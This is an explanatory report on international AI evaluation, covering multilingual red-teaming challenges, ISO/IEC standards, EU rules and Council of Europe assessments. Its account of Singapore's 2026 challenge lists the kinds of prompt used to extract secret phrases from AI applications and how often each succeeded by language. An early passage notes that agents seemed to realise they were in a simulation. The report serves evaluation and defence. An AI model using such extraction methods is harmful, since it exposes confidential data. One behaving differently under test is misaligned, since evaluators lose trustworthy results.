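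The organisers had learned from the second exercise and kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet. They also had the reviewers record whether each answer was coherent and in the right language. The smaller number of tasks and the single run remained weaknesses. In a few cases the agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation, which might have changed how they behaved.

The cybersecurity part, which did not compare languages, also revealed problems with the test software. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The scores may therefore understate what the tested models could do, although those tasks were still solvable and a more capable agent would probably have found a way around the faults.

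Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller exercise together. It used 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer support, and nobody tried to trick the agent (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The main result, summarised in Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), was that an agent can complete a task correctly and still mishandle sensitive data. This supports scoring competence and safety separately, which the larger exercise had failed to do.

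### Singapore's 2024 challenge on cultural stereotypes

The joint exercises mostly began with existing English prompts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead had people from each country write their own. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This kind of exercise, in which people deliberately look for a system's faults, is called red teaming.

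Reports of the challenge give different participant numbers because it had two stages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives figures for both stages.

| | In person, November 2024 | Online, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Answers that participants flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flagged answers that reviewers accepted as biased | 1,335 | 1,887 |

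*Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) mentions both stages but counts only the 54 people who came to Singapore. The combined total is 362 if nobody took part twice.

The 54 were specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Before the event, they discussed which prejudices mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants asked for caste, and South Koreans chose physical appearance. The Vietnamese chose age. Older people enjoy more respect in Vietnam, so these participants were worried about prejudice against the young, which a test covering only prejudice against the old would have missed.

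Participants then questioned four models in English and in a language of their region. They had to write as ordinary users would, without technical tricks. In one suggested prompt, an employee doubted whether the firm should keep a new colleague who might soon be pregnant, and asked how to raise this with the boss. Prompts that invited flattering stereotypes worked especially well. Models chose the South Korean province with the prettiest people, though they might have been less likely to name the one with the ugliest.

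IMDA reported that 86.1% of the successful attempts needed only one prompt. But participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and one point for succeeding with three, so the rules encouraged this result. IMDA also reported that 69.4% of the successes were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. These shares do not show how often attempts succeeded in each language. If participants made more attempts in their own languages, or wrote better prompts in them, regional languages would have a larger share even if the models were equally biased in English and regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills played some part.

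The challenge shows that local experts could quickly find stereotypes that the models repeated in ordinary conversation, but it cannot show how common such answers are. Its most useful results for other countries are probably the method and the collection of examples, which IMDA planned to turn into a reusable test.

### Singapore's 2026 challenge on data leakage

IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, switched to testing for leaks of confidential data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, AI and language. Participants tried to extract a secret phrase from each of seven simulated applications, both in English and in one of 12 regional languages (IMDA, 2026). The applications ran on two models, and each country was assigned one.

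Everyone solved at least one problem in English and one in their regional language, but only six people solved all seven in both. IMDA sorted their techniques into four groups and calculated how often attempts succeeded.

| Type of attempt | English | Regional languages (average across countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Using wording whose purpose the system may not recognise in that language | 48% | 59% |
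| Using unusual spellings or formats | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority or local manners | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as an ordinary task | 46% | 47% |

Two types of attack worked clearly better in regional languages than in English, one worked about equally well in both, and appeals to authority or manners worked better in English. These results support a narrower conclusion than IMDA's, which was that applications were more vulnerable to most types of attack in regional languages. The regional figures also combine 14 countries and two models, so they cannot show whether applications were more vulnerable in Lao or Korean, for example, than in English.

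The most striking comparison is also the least reliable, and it involves only one participant. An early summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), says this person needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. The summary gives a complicated argument as the English prompt and a simple question as the Khmer one, whereas the June report says the participant used the same simple question in both languages. The June report also shows that the question failed in Khmer when the secret was a different string of characters.

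Other observations are more useful for designing tests. Singaporean participants found that attacks in everyday Malay worked better than attacks in formal Malay translated from English. Vietnamese participants found an approach that worked well in Vietnamese but not as well in other languages, such as Malay. A team that only translated successful English attacks might therefore miss the ones most likely to work locally. IMDA also recommended testing each prompt repeatedly, because the same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time.

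### What the Network has agreed since

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed principles on 13 February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight principles, including stating the purpose of a test in advance, reporting enough detail for others to repeat it, and giving estimates of uncertainty. The last is that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. The document says this "may require multilingual and multicultural evaluations", but does not specify when, or how many languages would be enough.

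The US government described the agreement more cautiously. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls it a "preliminary consensus" and presents American participation partly as a way to promote practices that reflect American values. Members can evidently agree on how to report tests even if they want them for different reasons.

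The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for independent testers who use existing tests that software can score. It covers many of the issues from the pilot, such as recording the limit on an answer's length and reading the model's answers to find faults. It mentions languages only in the opening sentence, as part of the reason shared methods are needed.

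The guidance also leaves out most of what the later exercises tested. It does not cover tests of agents or of safeguards, including whether a model refuses harmful requests, and it does not explain how to write a new test or interpret the results. It may have been sensible to start with the simplest kind of evaluation, and the Network says it may address the others later. For now, the guidance can help an institute that wants to repeat the ten-language exercise to run the software, but it has no advice on translating the prompts.

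One rule in the guidance is to always score answers with the same criteria and the same grader, so that differences in scores come from the answers. This makes sense for comparing two models in English, but it could mislead testers who apply it across languages without further checks. The same model judge can be lenient in one language and strict in another, as happened with the agents, and its scores are then not comparable across those languages.

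The guidance requires testers to compare a model judge with people on a representative sample, but it does not say that the sample should cover each language separately. Covering each language would be expensive. In Japanese, reviewers read 400 of the second model's answers and found only 30 unacceptable. The judge missed 19 of those, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%. A more precise estimate would take many more human reviews, and testers would have to repeat the work in every language.

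The February statement also listed five open questions, none of them about language. By July, members had published articles on three. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone, Canada about how much information testers should share, and France about what to do first when money is short. Members had not published articles on whether a test should always start from a theory of how harm would occur, or on how flexible reporting templates should be. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces further guidance, with particular attention to agents, but no fourth joint exercise.

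## What technical standards require about context

The Network writes its guidance for people who test AI models. A company that wants to show foreign customers that it manages AI responsibly is more likely to use a technical standard, and the best-known ones come from ISO and the IEC. These standards mention culture, affected groups and the place of use, but mostly let each company decide how to address them.

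### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

An international standard begins as a proposal to national standards bodies. If a majority of them approve it, experts in a working group write a first draft. Later drafts go to all member countries, where national committees give their opinions, as the Bureau of Indian Standards explains. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, works this way.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. ISO uses the same verbs. If a standard only says that a company "should" consult local people, a company that consults nobody can still conform.

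Following a standard is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it compulsory. A legislature can refer to a standard in a statute, and a hospital can refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate. The European Union gives companies a legal advantage for following certain standards but does not require them to.

Countries can also adopt an international standard as their own. India adopted the main AI management standard as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). The foreword draws particular attention to two differences from Indian practice. The text uses the term "International Standard", which readers should take to mean "Indian Standard", and it uses a comma as the decimal marker where Indian standards use a point. Electrical standards often come with declared national differences, but India added nothing to this one about its languages or about caste.

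### Processes, test methods and results

For a speech recogniser, a process standard might require the maker to test the product before each release. A test-method standard might specify how to count wrongly transcribed words, so that two laboratories count them the same way. Only a standard that sets results would limit errors, for example to five words in every hundred.

The main ISO/IEC documents on AI cover processes and test methods, while China's standard for generative AI sets a result to reach, a 90% pass mark.

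| Document | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Process requirements | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing an AI system's impact | Process guidance | Published in May 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies against 42001 | Requirements for certifiers | Published in July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Testing guidance | Published in 2025 |
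| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that works with text | Test methods | In development |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Ethical and societal concerns | Overview | Published in 2022 |

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which organisations control their work on AI. To conform, a company must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The standard's strongest requirement about context is that this assessment must take into account the society where people use each system and the jurisdictions that apply.

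Its other references to context are weaker. Culture, traditions and values appear in a note as examples of issues that may be relevant to a company. The guidance recommends considering human rights and the needs of children, elderly people, disabled people and workers. It also suggests recording which demographic groups a system suits. The standard mentions language only as an example of the format of a company's own documents.

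The company also decides how good its system has to be. It must have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it chooses the criteria. The guidance gives the example of a company that measures its system by the F1 score and then sets the value to reach. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of cases the system correctly flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Suppose two screening tools examine the same population, in which 200 people are ill. The first finds 160 of them and raises 40 false alarms, and the second finds 190 and raises 85. Both have an F1 score of 0.8, but the first misses 40 ill people and the second misses 10. Which tool is better depends on how much a false alarm harms patients. A company that chooses the F1 score has therefore made a decision about context,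 perhaps without noticing.

The standard's guidance recommends that performance tests resemble real use as closely as possible, so a careful company would test locally, for example by testing a Tigrinya chatbot in Tigrinya. But a company can leave out any of the guidance without explaining why. It can also exclude any of the standard's 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and giving people a way to report harm, if it gives a reason.

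This flexibility is justified because the standard is meant for organisations of any size in fields as different as health, defence and finance, and no list of languages or error rates could suit them all. A finding about a company's procedures may also stay useful for longer than a test score. If a company tests every update properly, its certificate is still informative after the model changes, when last year's score may be of little use.

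### More detailed guidance on impact and ethics

ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment in more detail. Its final draft, which ISO (2025) circulated in January 2025, lists culture, traditions and values among the external factors that can shape an assessment. It also recommends considering a new assessment when a company changes where it operates or expects to operate. In the published version (ISO, 2025), the part on documenting where and how people will use a system has a clause headed "Geographical area and languages". A company that follows this guidance would at least have to think about which languages its users speak.

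However, 42005 is guidance, so an assessment that finds serious harm does not automatically stop a product. The draft also lets companies limit assessments to risky systems and define which systems are risky enough. The British trade body techUK overstates what 42005 does when it says in *Why consider AI system impact assessments* that it ensures the safety of AI outputs. UNESCO and the Council of Europe have their own methods for assessing impact.

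ISO/IEC TR 24368 gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. IEEE, the international association of engineers, published a process standard, IEEE 7000, in 2021. Designers who follow it identify the values of the people a system may affect and turn them into design requirements. This can bring local values into a product if the designers consult local people, but the standard doesn't establish which values should take priority when people disagree.

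### What certifiers have to know

ISO/IEC 42006 is for the bodies that audit companies against 42001. According to ISO (2025), it adds AI-specific rules to an existing standard for certifiers of management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess those certifiers.

The final draft from ISO (2025) bars certifiers from advising a client on AI management or carrying out the client's internal audits, because they would then be judging their own work. Auditors must know about AI, relevant law, the client's business and the "technical area", which the draft describes by the type of AI, such as image recognition, and its application, such as healthcare. Under that description, an audit of a Telugu health chatbot would not require someone who reads Telugu unless the certifier added that requirement.

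The draft also requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent in case they cause damage. According to the draft, this covers only failures to meet the organisational duties in 42001, not product liability, so a certifier that approves a company's management system is not guaranteeing the company's chatbot.

### A certified chatbot and a buyer in Mozambique

Imagine a company in Lisbon called Vela that makes a medical chatbot. Patients describe their symptoms in Portuguese, and the chatbot tells them how soon to see a doctor. Vela decides to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

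Vela begins by defining the scope, the part of its work that the management system will cover. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), from the certification body ISOQAR, advises companies to state their role and the activities covered. Vela writes that it develops and provides a chatbot for assessing symptoms. It then lists the laws that apply in Portugal, appoints people responsible for safety and assesses how the chatbot could affect Portuguese patients.

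Next, Vela decides that the chatbot may wrongly reassure at most 2% of patients who need urgent care. It tests 500 past cases that doctors had judged urgent, and the chatbot misses eight of them, or 1.6%, which Vela records as a pass. With so few missed cases, however, the true rate could be from about 0.8% to 3.1%, so the chatbot may not meet Vela's limit. A competitor could set its limit at 5% and also be eligible for a certificate.

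Vela compares its controls with the 38 in the standard and explains in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses and which it leaves out. It runs an internal audit, and its managers review the results. Auditors from an independent certifier then interview staff and examine the records. They check whether Vela set criteria, tested against them and dealt with problems, but they don't have to repeat the test of 500 cases. Vela receives its certificate, and the auditors return periodically to check that the system still works.

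A hospital in Maputo, the capital of Mozambique, now wants to buy the chatbot. Portuguese is the official language there, so Vela doesn't need to translate it. But many Mozambicans speak another language at home and may describe symptoms differently in Portuguese. Malaria is also common in Mozambique and rare in Portugal, so advice to rest at home with a fever may be dangerous in Maputo even if it is sensible in Lisbon.

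| What the hospital wants to know | Does the certificate tell it? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone independent examined how Vela manages AI? | Yes | Proof that the certifier is accredited |
| Does the management system cover this chatbot? | Only if the scope includes it | The full scope statement |
| Which controls did Vela leave out? | No | The statement of applicability |
| How often does the chatbot miss urgent cases? | No | The test report, with the number and type of cases |
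| Did Vela consider patients in Mozambique? | No | The impact assessment |
| Is the chatbot legal in Mozambique? | No | Advice from a local lawyer |

BSI, which sells certification, acknowledges that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. Accreditation by a body such as UKAS gives the hospital some reason to trust the certifier. How far the hospital can rely on an accreditor in another country depends on agreements between accreditation bodies.

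The certificate also gives the hospital a reason to ask for Vela's new impact assessment, which has to take account of society and law in Maputo if Vela deploys the chatbot there. But the standard doesn't give the hospital a right to see it. Vela decides which interested parties may read the results, so the hospital would be wise to make access a condition of the contract.

A separate product certificate could address the question of missed cases. The Bureau of Indian Standards' draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) allows a scheme to combine product and management system certification. The draft of 42006 likewise lets product certifiers use a 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. But someone would first have to specify how often a symptom chatbot is allowed to be wrong, and in which populations.

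### Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2 gives an overview, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* lists repeatable tests and checks for bias, changing data and poor data quality among its uses. Part 3 covers methods for verifying and validating AI systems, including simulation, and cites MLCommons benchmarks as examples. Part 7 covers red teaming.

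On 20 April 2026, Singapore announced that it had proposed part 8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. The proposal is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). It builds on Singapore's testing tools and on a programme in which organisations try out AI assurance on real applications. SC 42 was about to discuss it at a meeting in Singapore, where more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies were expected.

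The Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* shows that the project had reached the end of the vote on new proposals by 10 June 2025, ten months before the announcement. ISO lists it as a new project, at stage 20.00, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. National bodies therefore still have to comment on the text before ISO can publish it. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard. The head of IMDA warns in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) that standard-setting cannot move "at a glacial pace".

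The project's public description does not mention languages or cultural adaptation. It covers systems that take in and produce text, which would leave out a voice assistant for people who cannot read. IMDA has run red-teaming exercises with participants from across Asia and is well aware of the problem, so a later draft may cover it.

Reproducibility alone would not be enough. Two laboratories could use the same badly translated Swahili question and get the same misleading score. To make results useful across languages, the specification could require testers to report who adapted the questions and whether native speakers checked them, and to compare the model judge with human reviewers separately in each language. It could require all of this without setting a pass mark.

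### The Seoul Statement and what has followed

In the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025, the three main international standards organisations, ISO, the IEC and the ITU, committed to including "socio-technical dimensions" in their standards. According to the text in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), the effects of AI depend on the context in which people develop and use it, and on how it interacts with people, organisations and society. Using a fever chatbot alone at home would therefore be a different case from using it beside a nurse.

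The organisations also promised to deepen their understanding of how standards relate to human rights, to include more kinds of people in their work, and to help countries build skills. The statement has no deadlines or measure of success, and it does not require committees to revise any existing standard.

The ITU sent the statement to the advisory group for its standards work in January 2026. In April, alongside the SC 42 meeting, ISO held a workshop on AI standards for officials and standards bodies from 15 countries, and Singapore and the American national standards body trained participants from Southeast Asia. Both events fit the commitment on skills, although Enterprise Singapore does not present them as results of the statement. They may help more countries take part in writing standards, but they did not add a requirement about context to any standard.

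### The European standards and their delays

The European Union's AI Act gives technical standards a much larger legal role. The Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. National delegations write and vote on the text, and independent consultants check whether it matches the law.

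If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it must then justify its method.

iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) shows that Slovenia published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in May 2026, but a European standard creates a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act only once it is cited in the Official Journal. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* also notes that 42001 concentrates on how organisations work, while the Act focuses on individual AI systems.

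The harmonised standards are late. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it and later aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. That change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

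White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reports that some organisations in the EU say they cannot comply effectively without the standards they were promised. Part of the delay is probably because AI is hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai note that a model can give different answers to the same question, that companies often depend on other people's data, and that test methods are immature. They suggest that laboratories check whether a measured property stays within agreed limits, since the exact answers may never repeat. Results should also come with confidence intervals, which would have exposed the weakness in Vela's 1.6% figure.

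### Why general standards need sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai do not think a general AI standard can set meaningful pass marks, because an error rate that people tolerate in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that specify shared methods and records, with a "profile" for each sector that adds its own measures and limits. A clinical profile might require a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of disease rates, and a check that the system's confidence is equally reliable in different demographic groups. A railway profile could use the same methods with quite different limits.

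This would deal with much of what 42001 leaves open. Vela could no longer choose its own limit for missed urgent cases, and a buyer could compare its chatbot with a competitor's. A hospital in Maputo could also see from the stated range of disease rates that a result from Lisbon might not apply there.

A medical profile written for Europe could contain nothing about Mozambique. Bisconti and Galisai say that tolerance for error depends partly on regulation and on what society expects, and both vary between countries as well as between sectors. The same argument therefore supports profiles for places and languages. But six sectors and the EU's 24 official languages would make 144 profiles, and few countries could afford to write or maintain so many. It would be more practical to keep one test method per sector and have local experts supply the cases, the correct answers and, where the law allows,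 the limits.

Luis Aranda, an OECD economist whom White quotes, said that standards explain what good AI looks like, "but they don't tell you how to measure good". So a profile that requires "fair" treatment of Tamil speakers is of little use until someone has written a reliable test in Tamil.

### Whether technical committees should settle social values

Engineers and company representatives have no democratic mandate to decide how a society should treat its members. If a committee wrote one of the competing measures of fairness into a standard, countries that adopted the standard would also adopt that choice. Many of the people affected would never see the standard, partly because ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for 42005 (ISO, 2025) and 159 for 42006.

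Standards officials do not claim that their work is free of values. In ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), the ITU's Seizo Onoe calls standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by". The difficulty is deciding whose principles those are. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) remarks approvingly that the global discussion had sounded very European for once, but critics outside Europe might see that as the problem.

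However, a product still reflects values even if the standard leaves them out. Under 42001, the company makes many of the choices the committee avoided, and it answers to even fewer people than the committee does. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) criticises AI standards that refer only to "applicable legal requirements", because the protection people receive then varies with local law. The group wants standards based on international human rights. That would give people in repressive countries more formal protection, but their governments also send delegates to the committees and may object.

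The European division of work is a better answer to the democratic objection. Elected legislators decide what a system must achieve, and technical experts decide how to show that it does. The boundary is not always clear, since a word like "appropriate" in a law can leave the experts with a political choice. This arrangement also gives no say to people outside the EU who use systems built to European standards.

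Committees can set reporting requirements without choosing a society's values. They could require a company to report its error rates separately for each language it sells in, and to say which local people it consulted, while leaving public authorities to decide what rate is acceptable. Even listing the groups to report on involves a judgement. Caste, for example, is missing from an American bias test. But a country can correct a list more easily than a hidden assumption, and India could add caste when it adopts the standard.

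## Intergovernmental bodies, treaties and their remits

Governments have a better claim than standards committees to settle questions of social value. Since 2019 they have produced many principles, treaties, panels and networks on AI, but most countries took no part in the early ones. In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven leading initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

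The seven countries were the members of the G7, as expected, since only they could have joined the G7's own statement. The figure of 118 is more informative because it represents about 61% of the UN's members.

Participation has widened since then. The law firm RPC's guide *AI Regulation Globally* (2026) records that 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026. Every UN member can join the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and at least 37 countries have signed an agreement to found an AI organisation in Shanghai. But endorsing a declaration does not help a country find out whether a chatbot works in its languages. Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that every existing instrument is too narrow in scope, excludes too many countries,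 lacks enforcement, or has several of these faults.

### UNESCO's principles and assessments

Almost every country belongs to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the Recommendation commits all 194 member states to principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. A UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty, though, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. The United States has given notice that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

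On culture, the Recommendation encourages governments to examine how translation tools and voice assistants affect human language, including endangered languages and local dialects, but it does not explain how to test a voice assistant in these languages or dialects.

UNESCO offers two tools for putting the principles into practice. One, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, helps a government judge how well its laws and institutions can deal with AI. UNESCO developed it at the request of member states, whose capacities differ widely, and has used it with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. The organisers of India's assessment, published in February 2026, consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).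 The tool assesses countries, not products, so a well-prepared health ministry could still buy a translation system that mistranslates "antibiotics" as "insecticide".

The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single AI system. A team first describes the project and who is working on it, and considers whether automation is a good idea. For each of the Recommendation's principles, UNESCO then asks whether the team has adequate safeguards and what good or harm the system could do in the place where people will use it.

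Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study written with help from AI, describes how public bodies and a company in Latin America tried the assessment, usually in one or two half-day sessions. In Bogotá, officials assessed the city's chatbot, Chatico, and raised questions about how it handled citizens' data. In Paraguay, a company found that parts of the assessment did not match the country's rules. Five public bodies in Peru needed a method flexible enough for both a farming tool and an energy regulator's system.

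Participants asked for plainer language and an online version that let them choose which sections to use, and UNESCO says it is using their suggestions to revise the tool. Apolitical notes that the published record does not detail what the institutions changed afterwards. The pilots are therefore fair evidence that the assessment starts useful conversations, but they do not show that it led to a better chatbot for people in Bogotá.

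*From principles to practice* (Isaifan, Tawalbeh and Hasna, 2025), a study from Qatar's education ministry, rated AI learning platforms on 18 criteria and converted the ratings to a total out of 100. Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, came first with 74.4% and the verdict "Recommended with Minor Adaptation". The plan for adapting it included adding Arabic, matching the local curriculum, training teachers and storing data locally. Adding Arabic is not a minor change for a pupil who reads no other language. A single total can hide such a gap because high marks on other criteria make up for it.

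### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first international treaty on AI designed to be legally binding.

The convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the same rules or take other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* shows that Norway will apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

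Parties must also take account of the context in which people use a system and, where appropriate, consider the views of those it may affect. They must monitor risks and, where appropriate, require testing before a system's first use. A framework concerned with contextual fit should cover these subjects, but "where appropriate" leaves each government wide discretion. The convention has no common test and does not oblige parties to accept each other's results. The parties will meet to review how it is working but will have no power to impose fines.

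By October 2026, 21 parties had signed the treaty: 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No country in Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia had signed. Signing alone does not bind a government to carry out the treaty. Only the EU had also ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Moldova, Canada and Israel have told a Council of Europe committee that they are trying to speed up ratification (Council of Europe, 2026). If all three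 ratified, the treaty would have four ratifications including the EU's, but only Moldova's would be from a member state. If the last ratification needed came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

### How a HUDERIA assessment brings in local law and people

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes a way to assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Using it is voluntary, even for countries that join the Council's convention on AI. One of its examples is a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears, eviction and complaints. Suppose the housing office in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, wants one.

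The office first writes down what the chatbot is for, what data it uses and who could be affected. Those people might include tenants in debt, their children, and people who speak Russian better than Romanian. The Council of Europe recommends a team with technical and non-technical members.

The team then looks for conditions that make harm more likely, which is the first step that requires knowledge of local law. It asks whether housing is heavily regulated and which obligations apply to the chatbot's answers. A Moldovan lawyer would have to explain how much notice a landlord must give and how long a tenant has to appeal. The team also asks whether some groups already face discrimination in housing, whether the training data represent the people affected, and whether staff know enough to correct the chatbot. A certificate from the chatbot's maker can support the assessment but not replace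 it.

Next, the team lists possible harms, using 17 areas of concern such as privacy, access to justice and equality. The guidance on equality includes language, birth and social origin among the characteristics that the law may protect. Caste is not listed, but the list is explicitly open, so an Indian team could add it.

The team judges each harm by its scale (how serious it would be), its scope (how many people it would affect and for how long), its reversibility and its probability. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, the error may affect only a few people, but a family could lose its home and find it very hard to get back.

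HUDERIA leaves the team to decide how to combine the four judgements, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose the team rates the missed deadline from 1 to 5 on each variable, where 5 is worst:

Scale 5, scope 1, difficulty of reversal 5, probability 1

Multiplying the ratings gives 25 out of a possible 625, which looks negligible, while averaging them gives 3 out of 5. If the team treats any harm rated 5 for scale as high risk, the missed deadline goes to the top of the list. The Council of Europe suggests giving weight to grave harms that affect few people, which counts against simple multiplication, but it does not require any formula. A "low risk" finding might therefore mean something different in Chișinău than in Tbilisi.

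The team can now stop if the risks are insignificant or if the system is incompatible with human rights. The team also asks whether AI is the right solution, since a telephone line staffed by housing advisers might work better.

If the risks are serious, the office can consult the people affected. It first works out who is most at risk and who has the least influence over the project. The team then considers what its members' backgrounds might cause them to miss, for example if none of them rents a home or speaks Russian. It sets objectives and chooses a method that people can use. An online survey would be a poor way to reach tenants without internet access.

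The team uses what it has learned to reassess the harms in more detail. One useful measure is exposure, the share of a group that a system harms. If the chatbot misleads 200 of 10,000 tenants who write in Romanian and 100 of 500 who write in Russian, it harms more Romanian speakers, but their exposure is 2%, compared with 20% for Russian speakers.

The office then chooses what to do about each harm. The preferred option is to avoid it, perhaps by having the chatbot pass all questions about appeals to a lawyer. Otherwise the office can reduce the harm, restore what the tenant lost or, as a last resort, pay compensation. Moldovan and international law determine which legal remedies a tenant has. The office repeats the assessment when the law, the chatbot or how people use the chatbot changes.

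Local law therefore comes in at several stages, whereas consulting local people is a single optional stage. The consultation stage is also less developed. When the Council of Europe published the method in April 2026, it had written detailed questions on risk but not yet the corresponding material on consultation. The method also has no test questions of its own. An office using it would check whether someone had tested the system properly and chosen suitable performance measures. It should therefore discover if nobody had tried the chatbot in Russian, but somebody else would have to write the test.

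### What happened when people used it

The main published trial took place in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice* says the Ministry of Digital Transformation gave each participating company a mentor with a legal focus. The companies' products included a video analysis platform, tools for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a fitness app and a program that fills in doctors' reports.

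Participants asked for basic training in human rights, which the organisers provided. They also wanted help checking compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. The last request suggests that the freedom to choose a scoring method caused them practical difficulty. In August 2025, the ministry added HUDERIA to the services in its AI "sandbox", a programme where companies can try out products with official guidance.

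Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot a blueprint for making the convention work, but they are not independent observers. Leslie is a professor at Queen Mary University of London, which helped develop the method, and Klymchuk advises the ministry. They do not say how many risks the companies found, which products changed, or whether the people affected took part. The companies had mentors, so the pilot is weak evidence of how a small firm would manage alone.

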